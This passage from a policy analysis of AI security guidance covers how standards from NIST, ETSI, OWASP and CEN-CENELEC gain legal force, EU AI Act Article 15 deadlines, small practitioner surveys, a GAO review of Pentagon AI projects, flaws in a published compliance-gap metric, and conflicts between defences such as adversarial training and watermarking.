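It makes sense to involve people who build and attack AI systems in writing guidance, because they know things that government staff do not. Researchers from Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, helped write the November 2026 taxonomy draft (Vassilev et al.). ETSI's background references include frameworks from Google, Amazon, Cisco and OpenAI, as well as Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software.

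These companies also stand to gain from how the guidance is written. A developer that already publishes hashes loses nothing if a standard requires them, whereas compulsory independent testing could be expensive and embarrassing. A supplier of security software would benefit if a guideline described its product's method as good practice. This does not prove that companies weakened ETSI's provisions on testing. There are innocent reasons to recommend independent testers rather than require them, since a small firm might be unable to afford them and there may not be enough qualified people.

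Open comments make it easier to see who influenced the guidance, though some organisations can still take part more than others. Comments on NIST's profile are subject to release under US freedom of information law, so a critic could compare them with the changes in the next draft. NIST also asks patent holders to declare any patent needed to follow the guidance, and may require them to offer licences free or on reasonable terms. This makes it harder for a company to steer the text towards a method it owns and then charge for its use. But a large company can pay staff to attend every workshop and read every draft, while a hospital's only security specialist may not know that the comment period has opened. NIST could reduce this imbalance by asking a few hospitals and small retailers to try a draft overlay and report what they could not understand or afford.

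## Legal force, adoption and evidence of effect

A security guideline for machine learning usually gets its legal force from another document. For example, a retailer's lawyers might copy part of a guideline into the contract with the company that supplies the retailer's language model. A judge might also consult a guideline to decide whether the retailer took reasonable care.

### Contracts, courts and statutes

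If a retailer's contract requires its AI supplier to run the tests in a specific version of OWASP's AI Testing Guide, a supplier that skips them breaks the contract, even though OWASP's volunteers have no authority over suppliers. But a small retailer will struggle to get such a clause, because large AI companies tend to offer most customers the same terms.

Governments can use their buying power to set security requirements for suppliers. The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, does this for AI. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to adopt an AI security policy that covers threats such as prompt injection and model tampering. Section 1513 requires it to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as data poisoning and theft, and to apply the framework to contractors through its procurement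 rules. Both sections apply to the department rather than to companies, so a supplier is bound only once the requirements are in its contract.

A court may have to set the level of care if no contract or statute does. US courts generally accept a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful organisation would do, but do not treat it as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, the hospital could lose a case over poisoned notes even if no other hospital screened its notes, provided screening was cheap and the danger well known. Showing that it had followed a guideline would help its defence but not guarantee success.

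Lawmakers can also make compliance with a guideline a formal defence. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), Colorado's original AI Act did this for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks in general, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Colorado repealed and replaced the act in 2026. Executive orders can be revoked even faster. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 AI order in January 2025. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, counted over 100 requirements for federal agencies in that order. NIST's framework, which the order had promoted, is still in use. A company that adopts a guideline mainly for legal protection may therefore complete the paperwork and later lose that protection.

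### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include those used for listed purposes, such as sorting job applications, or in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. The company that screens applicants would have to comply. The hospital's duty would depend partly on whether its summary-writing system counts as a medical device. The article would probably not apply to the retailer's refund assistant.

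These duties do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Companies may choose how to meet Article 15. Authorities must presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, but only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The candidate for cybersecurity is prEN 18282, which a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is drafting. Its scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the same attacks as Article 15 in nearly the same words. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, gives 15 May 2026 as the draft's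 publication date and 15 July as the end of the public enquiry.

Comments from that enquiry might not change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI Act standards that lets the committee skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. Companies get the standard sooner, but this could give legal weight to mistakes that reviewers have already pointed out.

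The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, as DIN explains, so a company would need other guidance for its passwords and servers. ETSI's European standard of December 2025 covers many of the same topics as the draft, but it is a separate document, and a company that conforms to it may still not meet Article 15.

### What practitioners report

The rules do not show how many organisations screen their training data or attack their own models, and the available studies of practitioners are too small to show it either. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students. They recruited the professionals through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for alumni of the researchers' university.

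Five of the 12 professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Even if the 12 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion would run from 15% to 72%. About two-thirds of the professionals thought security measures could reduce a model's accuracy, which may help explain why companies hesitate to adopt them.

Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This is plausible, but they ran six such tests on 12 people. With a standard correction for multiple tests, each result would need a p-value below about 0.008, and only the result for a background in privacy meets that threshold.

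The students were security enthusiasts, and about 93% had already played capture the flag. Nine had used such games to learn about attacks on websites, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. After two exercises that included poisoning a bakery's chatbot, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The researchers did not test whether the students could then protect a real system.

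Kakkad and colleagues also cite two larger studies done before chatbots became widespread. In one, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders at 28 organisations lacked the skills to secure their systems. In the other, 72 practitioners showed low awareness of threats to security and privacy. None of these is a representative survey, and even a random sample of 72 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A statistics office could get a better answer by asking several thousand randomly chosen businesses specific questions, such as when they last tested a model against prompt injection.

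### A Pentagon memo and ten AI projects

In October 2026, GAO published a review of ten military AI projects that shows what can happen to guidance without legal force. The review concerned the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which emphasize oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. GAO did not check security controls such as encryption or penetration testing, so the review is only indirect evidence about security guidelines.

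The Pentagon had issued the tenets in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She added that people who build AI tools at the Pentagon understood that the tenets were important, though not rules.

GAO surveyed one official about each of ten projects. Most reported at least initial steps towards following the tenets, but four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Six said that their teams had identified risks in operating the system. Some projects were at an early stage, when gaps in the plans matter less because there is still time to fill them. GAO selected the ten from more than 300, so the results don't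 show how common these problems are across all the Pentagon's AI projects.

The department had also given the tenets little support. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that during that gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that joint discussion could have eased. The department agreed to address the staffing shortage and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

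GAO did not compare the memo with a binding instruction that had equally few staff, so it is unclear whether the memo's lack of force was to blame. A binding order might have done no better if nobody was available to explain it or check the results. The Pentagon's security rules have one practical advantage, because an official must authorise a system before it can operate, so somebody has to look at the evidence.

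### Measuring gaps in the documents

An organisation could follow a guideline fully and still be insecure if the guideline has gaps. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, identified several in the standards of the time, as Technology's Legal Edge's *ENISA identifies gaps in approaches to the cybersecurity of AI* (2023) explains. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) attempts to quantify such gaps, but its method does not support its best-known figure, that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed.

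Five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's framework, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "security concern" wherever an organisation could weaken its security by following the text as written. For example, NIST's framework uses the phrase "acceptable limits" without defining it, and the ICO only suggests that organisations map their data flows. The researchers recorded 136 concerns in total. They rated each for probability, from 1 to 5, and severity, from 1 to 4, and combined the ratings into four levels of risk. They then calculated a "compliance-security gap":

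gap = 100 × (concerns rated high or extremely high) / (all concerns)

This formula leaves out everything a document handles well. Suppose the researchers find one flaw in one guideline and rate it as high risk, then find 100 flaws in another and rate 50 of them as high risk. The first guideline has a gap of 100% and the second a gap of 50%, although the second has 50 times as many high-risk flaws. A gap of 69% would mean only that the researchers rated 69% of the flaws they found as high risk.

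The published percentages also do not match the published counts.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The counts here follow the paper's detailed discussion because one of its tables swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI. Elsewhere the paper gives NIST's gap as 56.41%. The three gaps are almost equal when recalculated, so the data don't support ranking the ICO's toolkit as the worst.

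The researchers were more careful in their reading than in their arithmetic. They agreed closely about what counted as a concern, scoring 0.84 to 0.90 on a measure that corrects for chance. Four outside experts reviewed some of the concerns, mostly the serious ones, and rejected several. For instance, they persuaded the researchers that an organisation could make advice to consult a data protection officer enforceable by keeping a record of each consultation. But agreement among readers does not show that a vague phrase leads to attacks. The researchers illustrate the danger of the toolkit's vagueness with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which failed in 2016, four years before the date they give for the toolkit.

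The researchers acknowledge that none of the three documents was primarily a security guideline. They chose these documents because many organisations use them as security guidelines. Their list of concerns could help an editor improve the wording, but a hospital should not use the percentages to choose between frameworks.

### When defences interfere with one another

Clear guidance can also fail if the measures it recommends work against each other. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes software built to test defences in combination. Of the 35 published defences the team started with, 11 had no public code, four were for tables of data rather than images, and six had faults the team could not repair. The team put 11 of the remaining 14 working defences into its system. A recommendation to use the latest published methods may therefore send an organisation to software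 it cannot obtain or run.

The team tested more than 700 combinations of the 11 defences on a small model that sorts pictures into ten categories. It counted a conflict when a combination made at least one measure of performance worse by more than a set threshold, starting at 2%. Of 15 pairs that earlier researchers had also considered, eight conflicted. One conflict was between adversarial training, which trains a model on manipulated inputs so that it resists evasion, and watermarking, which plants a hidden mark so that owners can recognise a stolen copy. Adversarial training tended to suppress the mark. Adversarial training also conflicted with differential privacy, which would be a problem for a hospital that wanted its scan classifier to resist manipulated images without leaking patients' records.

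Removing outliers before training did not conflict with differentially private training. Combining outlier removal with adversarial training improved the results of both.

In some combinations, swapping the order of outlier removal and watermarking changed watermark detection by more than 5% without affecting the outlier results. One possible reason is that watermarked examples are deliberately unusual, so a filter may wrongly flag them as poisoned.

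These results come from one small model and one set of images, and two versions of the same defence may behave differently. Earlier researchers had reported no conflict for some pairs of defences that Sharma and colleagues found to conflict. Each defence also kept its original training settings, so better settings might remove some conflicts. The hospital can't determine from these results whether its own defences conflict, so after adding one it should repeat all its security tests, including those for threats that the new defence does not address.

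### Vague wording, duplication and cost

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises existing guidance, including NIST's framework, for lacking fixed rules that turn evidence about a system into a severity rating. Such rules would make ratings more consistent between assessors, though the gap percentages above show that a precise formula can still measure the wrong thing. General wording stays relevant for longer, but a company subject to Article 15 may learn only after an incident what counted as "appropriate" security.

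Duplication is easier to demonstrate. The GuardAI research project collected 886 standards for its *D5.4 Review of EU and international standards* (2026) before screening them for relevance. According to FedScoop's *AI requirements are racking up across government, GAO says*, GAO counted ten bodies with a role in oversight and 94 government-wide AI requirements for US federal agencies. Those totals overstate the burden on security staff, since many of the 94 requirements concern other matters, such as investment and lists of AI uses. Some overlap is also harmless, because one good penetration test can satisfy two guidelines that both require one. This is a strong argument for NIST's decision to build its overlays on an existing catalogue of controls.

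Small organisations have more reason to complain. If the hospital's only security specialist needed a day to document each of the 72 provisions in ETSI's standard, the work would take about a third of a working year. Choosing a document also takes time. *An Evaluation of Risk Management Standards and Frameworks* compares nine that might help protect the health data behind AI in medical devices. The text itself costs little by comparison. DIN sells the draft of prEN 18282 from €149.80, and NIST's and OWASP's guidance is free.

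Documentation takes time away from testing, so an organisation can comply without becoming secure. Supporters of requirements can reply that many organisations would do neither without them, and that a written rule helps a specialist persuade managers to pay for a test. Both effects are plausible. Guidance would be more useful to the hospital if it listed the few measures to take first, such as restricting who can edit the training notes, and left the fuller documentation until later.

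### Does following the guidance reduce incidents?

None of the studies discussed here links the adoption of security guidance to fewer or smaller incidents. GAO asked about compliance, the gap analysis assessed wording, and Sharma and colleagues measured defences in a laboratory. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* cites an increase of 55 AI-related security incidents in a public database in 2023, but that count doesn't show which victims had followed a guideline or how many organisations avoided an attack.

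Comparing incident counts between organisations that adopt guidelines and those that do not could mislead. Adopters may have more money and better staff, so they might have had fewer incidents anyway. They may also monitor their models more closely and report more of their incidents, which would make the guidance look harmful.

Incidents may also be too rare for a small study. Suppose 2% of organisations have a serious AI security incident each year and following a guideline cuts this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. They could use a smaller sample if they measured resistance to attack instead. For example, they could randomly choose which of 100 similar organisations receive help following a guideline, then have the same testers attack every organisation's systems a year later. This would show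 whether the guidance makes systems harder to break into, but not how much harm it prevents.

The EU's postponed deadlines offer another opportunity to measure the law's effect, because Article 15 will apply to recruitment systems eight months before it applies to AI in medical devices. Researchers could test both kinds of system before the first deadline, between the two, and after the second. Recruitment companies and device makers differ in many ways, and some will prepare early, but researchers could account for part of this if they began testing well before December 2027.
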